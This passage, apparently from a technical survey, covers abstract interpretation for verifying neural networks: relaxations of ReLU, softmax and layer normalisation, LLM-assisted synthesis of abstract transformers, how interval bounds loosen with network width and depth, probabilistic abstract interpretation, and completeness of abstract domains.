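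Chiu and colleagues also show that the remaining error comes from using a box to bound the inputs to a layer of ReLUs. If the inputs filled the box, some choice of α would give the exact minimum of a weighted sum of the outputs, but the true set of inputs is usually much smaller. The difference is large when the specification limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed images then form a ball, and the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the factor is 28.

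In program analysis, the designer usually fixes the left-hand sides of the inequalities in advance, and the analyser computes the constants on the right. This is called a *template domain*. Octagons, for example, are a template domain with left-hand sides ±x ± y. Fixing the left-hand sides suits an analyser that has to record facts at many points in a program before it is clear which ones a later instruction will need. A network verifier starts from a single question about the output, so it can fit every slope to that question. Astrée's ellipses are more like α-CROWN's bounds because they also have parameters, but Astrée takes their values from the filter's code instead of searching for them.

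### Smaller input sets with looser bounds

The domain of signs without an element for zero showed that an analysis can lose monotonicity when best abstractions are missing. With best transformers in the classical theory this cannot happen, because abstraction, concretisation and the operation on sets all preserve inclusion. DeepPoly's area rule is not monotone either, as the program

```
y := max(x, 0)
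z := y - x
```

shows. For x in [−2, 3] the rule picks y ≥ x, because 3 is greater than 2, and the analysis obtains z ∈ [0, 2], the exact range. For x in [−2, 1] the rule switches to y ≥ 0. The lower bound on z is then the minimum of −x, which is −1, and the analysis obtains [−1, 2]. The exact range is still [0, 2]. Shrinking the input interval has made the result worse, and it did so at the moment when the rule picked the smaller area.

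DeepZ's band behaves similarly. At x = 1, the band for [−1, 3] allows y from 0.75 to 1.5. The band for [−1, 1] has a lower slope, 0.5, and allows y from 0.5 to 1 at that point, so neither band contains the other there.

Both results are sound, so no proof becomes invalid, but a verifier that splits a set of inputs into parts can get a looser bound on a part than it had on the whole. It can avoid this by keeping the old bound whenever the new one is worse, since a bound that holds for a set also holds for its subsets. Fixing α in advance also removes the effect at a single ReLU, because the line y = αx then does not depend on the interval, and the upper edge over a smaller interval never lies above the upper edge over a larger one.

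### Bounding several neurons together

The slopes α change only the lower bounds, and sometimes the error comes from the upper ones. In the earlier DeepPoly example, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1],

```
x3 := x1 + x2
x4 := x1 - x2
x5 := max(x3, 0)
x6 := max(x4, 0)
```

back-substitution gave x5 + x6 ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. That calculation used only upper edges, so no choice of α can improve it. Storing the complete triangle for each neuron does not help either. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLU inputs equal 1, and the triangle over [−2, 2] allows each output to be as large as 1.5.

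The two triangles depend only on the separate intervals for x3 and x4. But x3 and x4 cannot both be close to 2, because their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. The sum x5 + x6 always equals one of 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. None of these can exceed 2, so x5 + x6 ≤ 2. The single-neuron constraints do not imply this joint constraint on two neurons.

The *k-ReLU* framework, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, derives such constraints for groups of k neurons. For the pair above, the analyser first uses back-substitution to bound x3 + x4 and x3 − x4 as well as x3 and x4. These bounds confine the inputs to a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), an octagon in Miné's sense. The analyser cuts the diamond along the two axes into four triangles. Both ReLUs are affine on each triangle, so the analyser can compute each triangle's image exactly. It then takes the convex hull of the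 four images in the space of x3, x4, x5 and x6. Since x5 + x6 ≤ 2 holds on every image, it also holds on the hull. PRIMA, a later method by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues, extends joint constraints to other activation functions and approximates the hull instead of computing it exactly.

AI2 also let one ReLU's result influence the next, since it cut and joined the whole shape one neuron at a time. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues note that applying the best abstract transformer for each neuron in turn need not give the best result for the layer, and that the precision can depend on the order of the neurons. The best joint transformer for a group of neurons is more precise, and separate groups can be processed in parallel.

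The computation required grows quickly with the size of the groups. A group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k pieces, and its hull lies in 2k dimensions. A layer of 200 neurons also contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, so an analyser can handle only some of the possible groups. It usually needs a linear-programming solver to exploit the resulting constraints, because plain back-substitution keeps only one upper and one lower expression per neuron.

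In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute joint constraints for only a few neurons and use adjustable single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose these few with heuristics that verifiers normally use to decide which ReLU to split into cases. The heuristics pick out neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose, and those neurons are also likely to benefit from a joint constraint. The resulting bounds are never looser than the single-neuron bounds the method starts from. Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tested local robustness on fully connected MNIST networks. The new version solved 49% more queries than the basic one and took 17% less time, so the tighter bounds saved more time than they took to compute. The comparison covers only methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show how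 the selective approach compares with PRIMA.

Semidefinite relaxations relate all the neurons at once. They describe the ReLU exactly, as y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, then replace the products of variables with the entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, as every true matrix of such products is. The *doubly non-negative* relaxation also writes each ReLU input as the difference of two non-negative numbers and requires the products of these numbers to be non-negative. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) used this relaxation to match the exact answer in 95% of queries on networks with ten hidden neurons and random weights, but their check that the solver has reached a true optimum does not yet scale. Chiu and colleagues instead build semidefinite constraints into bound propagation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with Euclidean limits on the perturbation,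 their method improved certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

### Products, softmax and layer normalisation

Some operations in a language model's network (also called a transformer, but unrelated to abstract transformers) take several uncertain inputs at once. In its *attention* layers, the network computes a score for each pair of words as the dot product of two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average a third set of vectors. Every factor in these products depends on the input, whereas in an affine layer one factor is a fixed weight.

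Suppose x = p + a and y = q + b, where p and q are fixed and a and b can each vary between −r and r. Then

xy = pq + p·b + q·a + ab.

A zonotope represents the first three terms exactly. The last lies in [−r², r²], and a simple transformer covers it with a new noise symbol. In a dot product of vectors with 64 components, these errors can add up to 64r², which is 0.64 for r = 0.1 and 0.0064 for r = 0.01. The error from products is therefore small for small input sets but grows quickly as the sets grow. Multi-norm zonotopes add to the usual noise symbols a group whose joint length is limited, so they can represent a Euclidean ball of inputs without first enclosing it in a box.

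The bounds on a softmax weight depend on how its formula is written. The weight for the first of two scores is e^(s1)/(e^(s1) + e^(s2)). If both scores range over [−1, 1], the numerator lies between 0.37 and 2.72 and the denominator between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these intervals gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The same weight can be written as 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)). Each score then appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.12, 0.88]. This form also suits a relational domain, because anything that raises both scores equally cancels in s2 − s1. With more scores, the denominator has more exponentials, whose errors add up, and a box cannot represent the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

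*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is affine and therefore exact. The division is harder because its numerator and denominator depend on the same values. Consider a layer of two neurons with x1 in [1, 3] and x2 in [−3, −1]. After the subtraction, the first value is (x1 − x2)/2. The standard deviation is also (x1 − x2)/2, so the normalised value is always 1. Interval division gives [1/3, 3] because it treats the two quantities as if they varied independently over [1, 3].

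The transformer also needs a lower bound on the standard deviation that stays well above zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, to avoid division by zero. If the interval for the variance reaches zero, the analysis may multiply the numerator by as much as 316. The true outputs are far smaller, since a normalised value in a layer of n neurons cannot exceed √(n − 1) in size, or about 28 for 768 neurons. To use this limit, a transformer must be designed for the whole operation rather than assembled from separate transformers for the squares, the root and the division.

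### Constructing transformers automatically

Each combination of an operation and a domain needs its own transformer and a proof that the transformer is sound. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write the transformers. One model proposes candidates in ConstraintFlow, a small programming language for this purpose. A checker looks for syntax and type errors, and another model repairs them. A tool based on the solver Z3 then tries to prove the candidate sound for every abstract element, and returns a counterexample if it is unsound.

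Gu and colleagues score each failed candidate, because a plain rejection would give the model little information about how close the candidate came to passing. The score measures how far the true outputs lie outside the candidate's bounds at a sample of points, with more weight where the function is steep. The next prompt contains the best failed candidate, its score and its counterexamples.

Gu and colleagues' main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. They say nobody had published a DeepPoly transformer for it that was sound on all intervals. In one failed attempt, the model Llama 4 Maverick used a single line as both the upper and the lower bound, which on [−4, 4] is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 the line gives 0.875 but the function equals 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. After more rounds of feedback, the model produced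 a sound version. GPT-5, the strongest of the four models tested, needed no counterexamples for this function.

Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends with a sound transformer after finitely many steps if every step lowers the objective function by at least a fixed amount. But nothing guarantees that a language model will find such an improvement, and the program stops after a set number of attempts. The solver is what ensures that an accepted transformer is sound, and its check does not depend on how the candidate was produced.

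For ReLU and HardTanh, the generated DeepPoly transformers proved exactly as many images robust as the handwritten ones. HardSigmoid had no handwritten transformer to compare with. The generated one proved 13% to 100% of correctly classified images robust, depending on the network.

Gu and colleagues checked the transformers for three more activation functions, GELU, ELU and sigmoid, by hand because Z3 could not handle the exponential and error functions in them. The one for GELU contains a mistake. GELU is common in language models and resembles a smoothed ReLU. The paper describes it as monotonic and uses its values at the two ends of the input interval as numerical bounds. On [−2, 0] these values are about −0.05 and 0, but GELU falls to −0.17 near x = −0.75, so the bounds exclude outputs that occur and the transformer is unsound. The proportions reported for GELU networks, up to 100%,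 therefore do not count as certified.

Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, avoid the separate soundness check. They construct a whole family of outputs that are all sound, and search it by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN searches over slopes. Their work concerns programs, and one of their examples is the assignment x := x − y when the analyser already has the octagon constraints

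x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11, x − y ≤ −1, x + y ≤ 21.

The new x is the old x − y, so it is at most −1. ELINA, a widely used library of numerical domains, saves time by using only the intervals for x and y, which gives an upper bound of 10 − 1 = 9. This bound is too loose to prove the program's assertion that x ≤ 0. Solving a linear program would give −1, but an octagon analysis would have to solve one for every pair of variables and choice of signs.

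Linear-programming duality gives a family of sound bounds that includes both ELINA's and the best one. Adding the inequalities x ≤ 10 and −y ≤ −1 gives x − y ≤ 9. Averaging this with x − y ≤ −1, where the latter has a weight w between 0 and 1, gives x − y ≤ 9 − 10w, which is valid for every such w. ELINA's bound corresponds to w = 0 and the best one to w = 1. Each gradient step moves w towards 1, and an analyser with little time can stop early and still have a sound bound.

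The method of Gomber and colleagues applies to any domain whose elements are systems of linear inequalities. It covers linear and quadratic assignments, including conditional ones, and can treat some sequences of instructions as a single operation. For example, a loop starts from x = 30 and y = 10 and repeats x := x + y and then y := 2*y. Each pass adds the old value of y to both variables, so x − y stays at 20. Between the two assignments, the relation is x − 2y = 20, which an octagon cannot express. An octagon analysis that takes one instruction at a time therefore loses the invariant, even with the best transformer for each instruction, while a transformer for the pair keeps it. In experiments with zones, octagons and polyhedra, the gradient search reached the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

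## How bounds loosen with width and depth

In the earlier example with three assignments, intervals gave [−7, 7] instead of [−3, 3], so they were too wide by a factor of a little over two. A network repeats such steps in every layer, and the factors multiply. Two variables are enough to show the effect of depth. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and let a layer compute their sum and difference:

```
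s := x1 + x2
d := x1 - x2
```

If x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], then s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], and interval arithmetic gives these ranges exactly. A second layer of the same kind computes s + d = 2·x1 and s − d = 2·x2, which also lie in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it does not account for the cancellation. Each further pair of layers doubles the exact range but quadruples the interval. After ten layers the exact range is [−32, 32] and the interval is [−1024, 1024].

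### A linear network with random weights

Each layer loosens the bounds more in a wider network. An example is a network of L layers with n inputs, n neurons in every layer and no activation functions. Its weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and each input can move by up to ε in either direction. Biases shift the ranges without widening them, so they do not matter here.

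The interval analysis goes one layer at a time. If every value entering a layer has an interval of radius r, a neuron with weights w1, ..., wn gets the radius r(|w1| + ... + |wn|). The average of |w| is σ√(2/π), so for large n each layer multiplies the radius by about nσ√(2/π). After L layers the radius is about

ε(nσ√(2/π))^L.

For the exact radius, one multiplies the weight matrices together first. Each entry of the product is a sum over the n^(L−1) paths that lead from one input to one output, and each path contributes a product of L weights. These contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is only σ^L·n^((L−1)/2). An output depends on n such entries, which gives an exact radius of about

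ε·n·√(2/π)·σ^L·n^((L−1)/2).

The ratio of the first radius to the second is (2n/π)^((L−1)/2), which does not depend on the size of the weights. For n = 1000, each added layer multiplies this ratio by about 25, so the intervals become relatively looser with depth.

| Neurons per layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 64 | 4,100 | 130 million |
| 1,000 | 25 | 640 | 400,000 | 4 trillion |

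The estimate assumes that the network is much wider than it is deep, so that the sums stay close to their averages. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved the two-layer case in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define *tightness* as the exact radius divided by the interval radius, so intervals with a tightness of 1 are exact. With 500 neurons between the two layers, the tightness is 0.056, which makes the intervals 18 times too wide. For deeper networks, they proved that the looseness grows at least exponentially with depth, but with a smaller exponent than in the estimate. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, their theorem guarantees that the intervals are at least about 640 times too wide, while the estimate gives a factor of 400,000.

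They also showed that putting ReLUs between two wide random layers improves tightness by a factor of √2, provided the input box is small enough that no neuron is unstable. About half the ReLUs then output 0, and the rest act as a linear layer of half the width.

Zonotopes and DeepPoly lose nothing on affine maps, so they return the exact range for the linear network at any width and depth. The factor of 400,000 therefore comes from the interval domain. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a true robustness property that interval analysis cannot verify. Repeating a layer over time steps also adds depth, but *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives conditions under which the radius stays bounded for any number of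 steps.

Looseness depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the exact ranges, not on their width alone. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that with a common weight initialization, the intervals widen by a factor of √n/4 at a layer with n inputs, which is 45 for their widest layer of 32,768 inputs. They remove this growth by starting from much smaller weights, but that shrinks the exact ranges in the same proportion, so the bounds stay just as loose.

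### Tightness in trained networks

Trained weights are not independent, so the estimate for random weights is only a starting point. Mao and colleagues showed that intervals are exact for two linear layers if and only if, for every input and output, the products of weights along all connecting paths have the same sign. The sum-and-difference layers violate this condition because the two paths from x2 to the first output contribute +1 and −1.

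The rule is very restrictive. If no weight or end-to-end coefficient is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a designer can choose only 19 of the 100 signs. Most useful functions need a sign pattern that the rule does not allow.

Mao and colleagues then measured tightness on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using boxes around the images small enough that no ReLU switches. One network was trained on images altered by PGD, an attack that uses repeated gradient steps to search for a harmful change. Another was trained with interval bounds over the whole set of allowed changes (IBP training), and a third with interval bounds over a small box inside that set (SABR).

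| Training | Tightness, trained for 2/255 | Accuracy | Tightness, trained for 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide on the first PGD network and nearly exact on the second IBP network. However, the IBP network classifies far fewer images correctly than the PGD network.

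Width and depth also have different effects under IBP training. When Mao and colleagues widened a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width, tightness fell slowly and the share of training images they could certify kept rising. When they varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers, that share peaked at seven layers, beyond which tightness rose again and accuracy dropped. This fits the estimate for random weights, in which bounds loosen polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training can offset the effect of width with moderate restrictions on the weights, but to offset the effect of depth it has to restrict them so much that the network fits the data worse.

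### Counting unstable neurons

For zonotopes and DeepPoly, the error depends on the number of unstable neurons and the width of their input intervals. At radius 0 the input set is a single point, so every neuron is stable and the linear bounds are exact. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that the number of unstable neurons rises in steps as the radius grows, and quickly in large networks. The number can never fall, because a neuron that switches between active and inactive inside one box also does so inside any larger box that contains it.

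A rough calculation shows how fast the rise can be. A neuron in the first layer is unstable if the perturbation can move its input further than that input's distance from zero. Suppose the neuron has n incoming weights, which are random with standard deviation σ, and the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. The neuron's input then has a standard deviation of 0.5σ√n. The perturbation can move it by εnσ√(2/π), which is about 1.6ε√n times that standard deviation. In a fully connected layer on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this makes 51% of the neurons unstable at ε = 2/255 and 99% at 8/255. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter on a colour image has only 27 inputs, so the shares are 5% and 20%.

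Deeper in a network, counting the unstable neurons exactly is an NP-complete problem, so researchers estimate the number from above or below. *Certified Training* (2022), the paper that introduced SABR, counts a neuron as unstable whenever its interval contains zero. By this count, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 65.5% of the neurons were unstable in a PGD-trained network, 3.67% in the SABR network and 1.18% in the IBP network. The count is an upper bound, and probably a poor one for the PGD network because its intervals are so loose.

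Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, instead ran networks on 50 random perturbations of each image and counted the neurons that switched, which gives a lower bound on the number that can switch. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained on attacks had about three times as many switching neurons as an IBP-trained one, compared with 55 times in the interval count on CIFAR-10. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ, but a loose interval count would produce a gap in this direction. For networks trained to be easy to certify, the sampled count was very close to the interval count, so the true number, which lies between them, is well established.

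*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examined MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs, all trained with a loss based on linear bounds. On average, 116 ReLUs could be unstable at radius 0.2, 151 at 0.3 and 173 at 0.4. The increase looks mild because each network was trained for its own radius. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) trains networks to have fewer unstable neurons, since an exact verifier may have to consider two cases for each one. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that the data also matter, with more unstable neurons where the classes lie closer together.

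*Certified Training* shows how much these errors matter for a proof by comparing three verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks, trained with SABR boxes of different sizes. The verifiers are intervals, DeepPoly and MN-BAB, which combines constraints on several neurons with case splitting. When the training box covered the whole set of allowed changes, as in IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As the boxes shrank, the share of images that intervals could certify dropped quickly, and DeepPoly's share dropped more slowly. MN-BAB's share rose at first, because the less restricted networks were more accurate, and fell only when the boxes became very small.

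### Worst cases that are real but rare

Even an exact bound can be far from what usually happens. Mao and colleagues consider a linear network that uses random directions to compress a high-dimensional input to k numbers and then restore it. For k = 100, interval analysis gives output ranges about 64 times as wide as the input intervals. The exact output ranges are about 8 times as wide as the input intervals, so the network itself accounts for one factor of 8 and interval analysis adds the other.

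A single linear function shows how rare such extremes can be. Let y = w1·δ1 + ... + wn·δn, where the weights are Gaussian as before and each perturbation δi is drawn independently and uniformly from [−ε, ε]. The largest possible value of y is

ε(|w1| + ... + |wn|) ≈ εnσ√(2/π).

A uniform variable on [−ε, ε] has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so y has a standard deviation of about εσ√(n/3). The worst case therefore lies √(6n/π) standard deviations from the mean, or about 77 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

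Random noise almost never brings y close to its maximum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, the probability that y reaches even half its maximum is at most e^(−n/(4π)), or about 10^−106. But y does attain its maximum, at the corner where every δi has the same sign as its weight. Intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra all compute this maximum exactly, and no other domain can lower the bound, because any sound bound has to include that corner.

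### Propagating probabilities

One response is to ask how likely each output is, instead of which outputs are possible. In *probabilistic abstract interpretation*, which Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky developed for programs from 2000 onwards, the analyser propagates a probability distribution. It divides the space of values into cells and stores one probability per cell. A matrix A adds up the probabilities of the points in each cell, and a second matrix G spreads each cell's total evenly over its points. G is the *Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse* of A, which gives the best least-squares reconstruction. Together, A and G replace the Galois connection of the classical theory. The abstract transformer for a layer spreads the probabilities with G, sends every point through the layer, and adds up the results in each output cell.

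*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2024) includes an example in which x1 and x2 are uniform on [−3, 3], the grid cells record only signs, and a neuron computes max(x1 + x2, 0). The analysis finds that the output is 0 with probability 1/2 and positive with probability 1/2. Interval analysis would give only the range [0, 6], without showing that half of the inputs lead to 0.

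Zhang and Wiklicky call the framework "not safe", in contrast to the classical one. It keeps part of soundness if the values form a finite set and every point goes through the layer, because every cell that a possible input reaches then gets a positive probability. But the probabilities can be wrong. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], the cells are [0, 1) and [1, 2), and two layers halve x and then double it. After the first layer the values fill [0, 0.5], but the analyser records only that they are in the first cell and spreads them evenly over it. After the second layer it puts half of the probability in [1, 2), where the true probability is 0, so depth causes errors here too. This example contradicts Zhang and Wiklicky's statement that composing the transformers of two layers gives the transformer of the composition.

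Their grid domain saves time by sending only the centre of each cell through the layer, 49 points instead of 490,000 in one two-dimensional example, but this gives up the remaining soundness. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and the grid has ten equal cells, so the highest centre is 0.95. For y = max(x − 0.97, 0), the analysis gives y = 0 with probability 1, although y is positive for 3% of the inputs.

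The largest network in the two papers is an MNIST classifier with 887,530 parameters. A grid over 784 pixels would have far too many cells, so Zhang and Wiklicky divided the image into 16 blocks and made each block entirely black or entirely white, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 images, few enough to run one by one. They report, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the answer "3" more likely. Although the network is a realistic size, the set of inputs is unrealistically small, and hardly any of the block patterns look like handwriting.

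The second paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), replaces the grid in two ways. The distribution domain stores a formula for the probabilities, such as a sum of three bell curves, and moves it through a layer by substituting the layer's inverse. This requires the layer to have an inverse, as 2x + 1 does. A ReLU has none because it maps every negative number to 0, and neither does a layer that reduces the number of variables. The cluster domain groups the inputs and, for each group, sends either a centre or a bell curve with a mean and a covariance through the network. All the examples have one or two dimensions, and none involves a trained network.

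Bounds on probabilities can also be proved. The bound of 10^−106 for the linear function is a theorem, and it holds for every n and every choice of weights once the constants are adjusted, provided the perturbations are independent and uniform.

### When an adversary chooses the input

An attacker need not follow that assumption. The worst case of the linear function is 77 standard deviations out, which random noise would not reach in the lifetime of the universe. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can reach it in one step, by adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from the others. For a network, the signs of the gradient give an approximate version of this step, which PGD repeats.

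CTBENCH reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks classified 78.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 35.9% when a strong attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. A better attack might lower the second figure, so it is not a guarantee. Mao, Balauca and Vechev note that many earlier defences looked robust until attackers adapted to them.

For sensor noise or dust on a lens, where nobody is searching for the worst case, a probability is often more useful than a worst-case bound, provided the assumed distribution resembles the real one. Against an adversary, only a bound over the whole set of inputs is enough, and it can be tight. For an IBP-trained network at the same radius, the verifier proved 35.28% of the test images robust and attacks left 35.48% correctly classified, so the true figure lies between the two. However, that network classified only 48.5% of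 the unaltered images correctly. For the PGD-trained network, the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

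## Completeness: when an approximation loses nothing

Interval bounds lose almost nothing on some trained networks and nearly everything on others. Program analysis has a theory of the ideal case, in which computing with shapes loses nothing. An abstract transformer f# is *complete* for an operation f if, for every set S of inputs,

α(f(S)) = f#(α(S)).

One can compute exactly and then abstract the result, or abstract first and then compute on shapes. Soundness only requires the second result to enclose the first.

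Completeness rules out false alarms for every property that the domain can express. Suppose the property is that all outputs lie in γ(a). By the Galois connection, f(S) ⊆ γ(a) holds exactly when α(f(S)) ⊑ a. By completeness, this is equivalent to f#(α(S)) ⊑ a, which is the condition the analyser checks.

A complete transformer, if there is one, is always the best transformer. Whether one exists therefore depends only on the operation and the domain. Writing ρ(S) for γ(α(S)), the enclosure of S, the condition becomes

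ρ(f(S)) = ρ(f(ρ(S))).

An enclosure is complete for a function when any two sets with the same enclosure have results with the same enclosure. Intervals are complete for the ReLU because it never decreases, so the interval around its results depends only on the smallest and largest inputs. They are not complete for |x|. The sets {−5, 5} and {−5, 0, 5} both have the interval [−5, 5], but their absolute values have the intervals [5, 5] and [0, 5].

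The two formulations are equivalent as long as enclosing a set twice gives the same result as enclosing it once. Mastroeni and Pasqua use this to extend completeness to domains without best abstractions, such as polyhedra and zonotopes.

Completeness measures only the loss from computing on shapes, not the loss from the choice of shapes. A domain whose single element means "any value" proves nothing, yet it is complete for every operation, as Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2023) point out in *How fitting is your abstract domain?*. They propose also requiring *adequacy*, which means that the computed result must be strictly more precise than some bound chosen in advance.

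A complete abstraction is also different from a complete verifier such as Reluplex. The one-element domain is a complete abstraction, but it can't be used to verify any useful property. Conversely, a complete verifier can use an incomplete domain and split the inputs into cases until the bounds are good enough.

### Loss under composition

The absolute value is a small ReLU network:

```
h1 := max(x, 0)
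h2 := max(-x, 0)
y  := h1 + h2
```

For x in [−1, 1], the best interval transformer for the whole function gives y ∈ [0, 1]. Composing the best transformers of the three lines gives h1 ∈ [0, 1], h2 ∈ [0, 1] and y ∈ [0, 2]. All the loss occurs at the addition. The pairs (h1, h2) that can occur fill only two edges of the unit square, where the sum is at most 1, but the intervals also allow the corner (1, 1), where the sum is 2.

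The result depends on how the program computes |x|. An if-statement that returns −x for negative x and x otherwise gives [0, 1], and the formula 2·h1 − x gives [−1, 3].

Completeness removes this dependence. If f# and g# are complete, then

α(g(f(S))) = g#(α(f(S))) = g#(f#(α(S))),

so their composition is complete too. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, note that a weaker condition is enough for best transformers to compose into a best transformer: the outer function g has to lose nothing on the sets that f actually produces. The sign rule of Mao and colleagues for two linear layers is a condition of this kind. It describes when the second layer loses nothing on the sets that the first layer makes out of boxes.

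### Refining a domain until it is complete

In 2000, Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Ranzato and Francesca Scozzari showed how to repair an incomplete domain by building its *complete shell*, the least refinement that makes it complete for given operations. For each element of the output domain, the construction finds the largest sets of inputs whose results all lie inside that element. It adds these sets to the input domain and closes the domain under intersection. If inputs and outputs share a domain, it repeats these steps until they add nothing new.

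For |x| and intervals, the largest set of inputs whose absolute values lie in [a, b], with a > 0, is [−b, −a] ∪ [a, b]. This set is not an interval, so the construction adds it to the domain. Intersecting such sets with ordinary intervals gives intervals with a symmetric gap around zero, such as [−7, −2] ∪ [2, 5]. Repeating the construction adds no further sets. The refined domain stores one more number per variable, the smallest absolute value, and represents {−5, 5} exactly.

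Removing elements from the output domain can also restore completeness. The *complete core* keeps as many elements as possible. For |x|, it drops every output interval with a positive lower end. The remaining domain is still enough to prove |x| ≤ 5 whenever this is true, but it can no longer express |x| ≥ 2.

For a sum x + y, the shell of the box domain must contain the half-planes x + y ≤ c, and for a neuron it must contain half-spaces whose coefficients are the neuron's weights. Pulling these back through the previous layer's ReLUs can produce non-convex sets, such as the interval with a gap. Continuing back to the network's input gives the exact set of inputs whose outputs lie in a given interval. Computing that set already solves the verification problem, so the shell shows what a domain is missing but doesn't give an efficient way to add it.

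Finite unions of polyhedra have long been available as a domain that loses nothing for ReLU networks. An affine layer maps each polyhedron to a polyhedron. At a ReLU, the analyser cuts each polyhedron in two, as AI2 does, but keeps the two pieces separate instead of joining them. In the example above, the analyser keeps two line segments for (h1, h2), and y has the range [0, 1] on each.

The analysis can produce up to 2^n pieces for n ReLUs, although many are usually empty. Its result is exact only if the domain can represent the input set, which is possible for a box around an image but not for a Euclidean ball.

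An analysis can be exact on every set it can represent and still be incomplete. Over the real numbers, |x| maps every interval to an interval, so an interval analysis of |x| alone is exact on interval inputs. Intervals are still incomplete for |x| because of sets like {−5, 5}. The analysis replaces this set with [−5, 5] and returns [0, 5], although |x| equals 5 at both points. For unions of polyhedra, exactness is enough, because each layer maps a union of polyhedra to another union of polyhedra.

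### Every useful abstraction is incomplete for some program

Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, fixed the abstraction and asked for which programs it is complete. They called the set of these programs its *completeness class*. Two abstractions are trivial: the identity, which abstracts nothing, and the one-element domain. Their theorem concerns programs in a Turing-complete language, that is, one that can express every computable function, and Carpenter and Giacobazzi restate it in three parts:

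- The completeness class of every abstraction is infinite.
- An algorithm can decide membership in the class if and only if the abstraction is trivial.
- If the abstraction is not trivial, no algorithm can list all the programs in the class, and none can list all the programs outside it.

An algorithm could easily "list" an empty set, so the third part implies that every non-trivial abstraction is incomplete for some program.

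Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove a version for a single input set S with a very small program. The proof uses a value a that lies in the enclosure ρ(S) but not in S, and a value b that some enclosure leaves out. The program returns b on input a and runs forever on every other input, so it returns nothing when started from S but can return b when started from ρ(S). For example, with intervals and S = {−5, 5}, a can be 0 and b can be 7.

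Turing-completeness matters for the second and third parts, whose proofs use the methods of Rice's theorem. It matters much less for the existence of an incomplete program, which only requires a program that singles out one value. A ReLU network can come close enough. The function

max(x + 1, 0) − 2·max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0)

is a spike of height 1 at x = 0, and it is 0 wherever |x| ≥ 1. On {−5, 5} it returns only 0, but on the interval [−5, 5] it takes every value from 0 to 1. Intervals are therefore incomplete for this network even if the analyser uses the best transformer for the whole function.

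This undecidability does not carry over to ReLU networks with rational weights. If boxes are incomplete for such a network with n inputs on some bounded set, they are also incomplete on a set of at most 2n points, because that many points are enough to touch every face of the box around the original set. Whether boxes are complete is therefore a question about finitely many real numbers and linear inequalities, which an algorithm can answer, though it may take a very long time.

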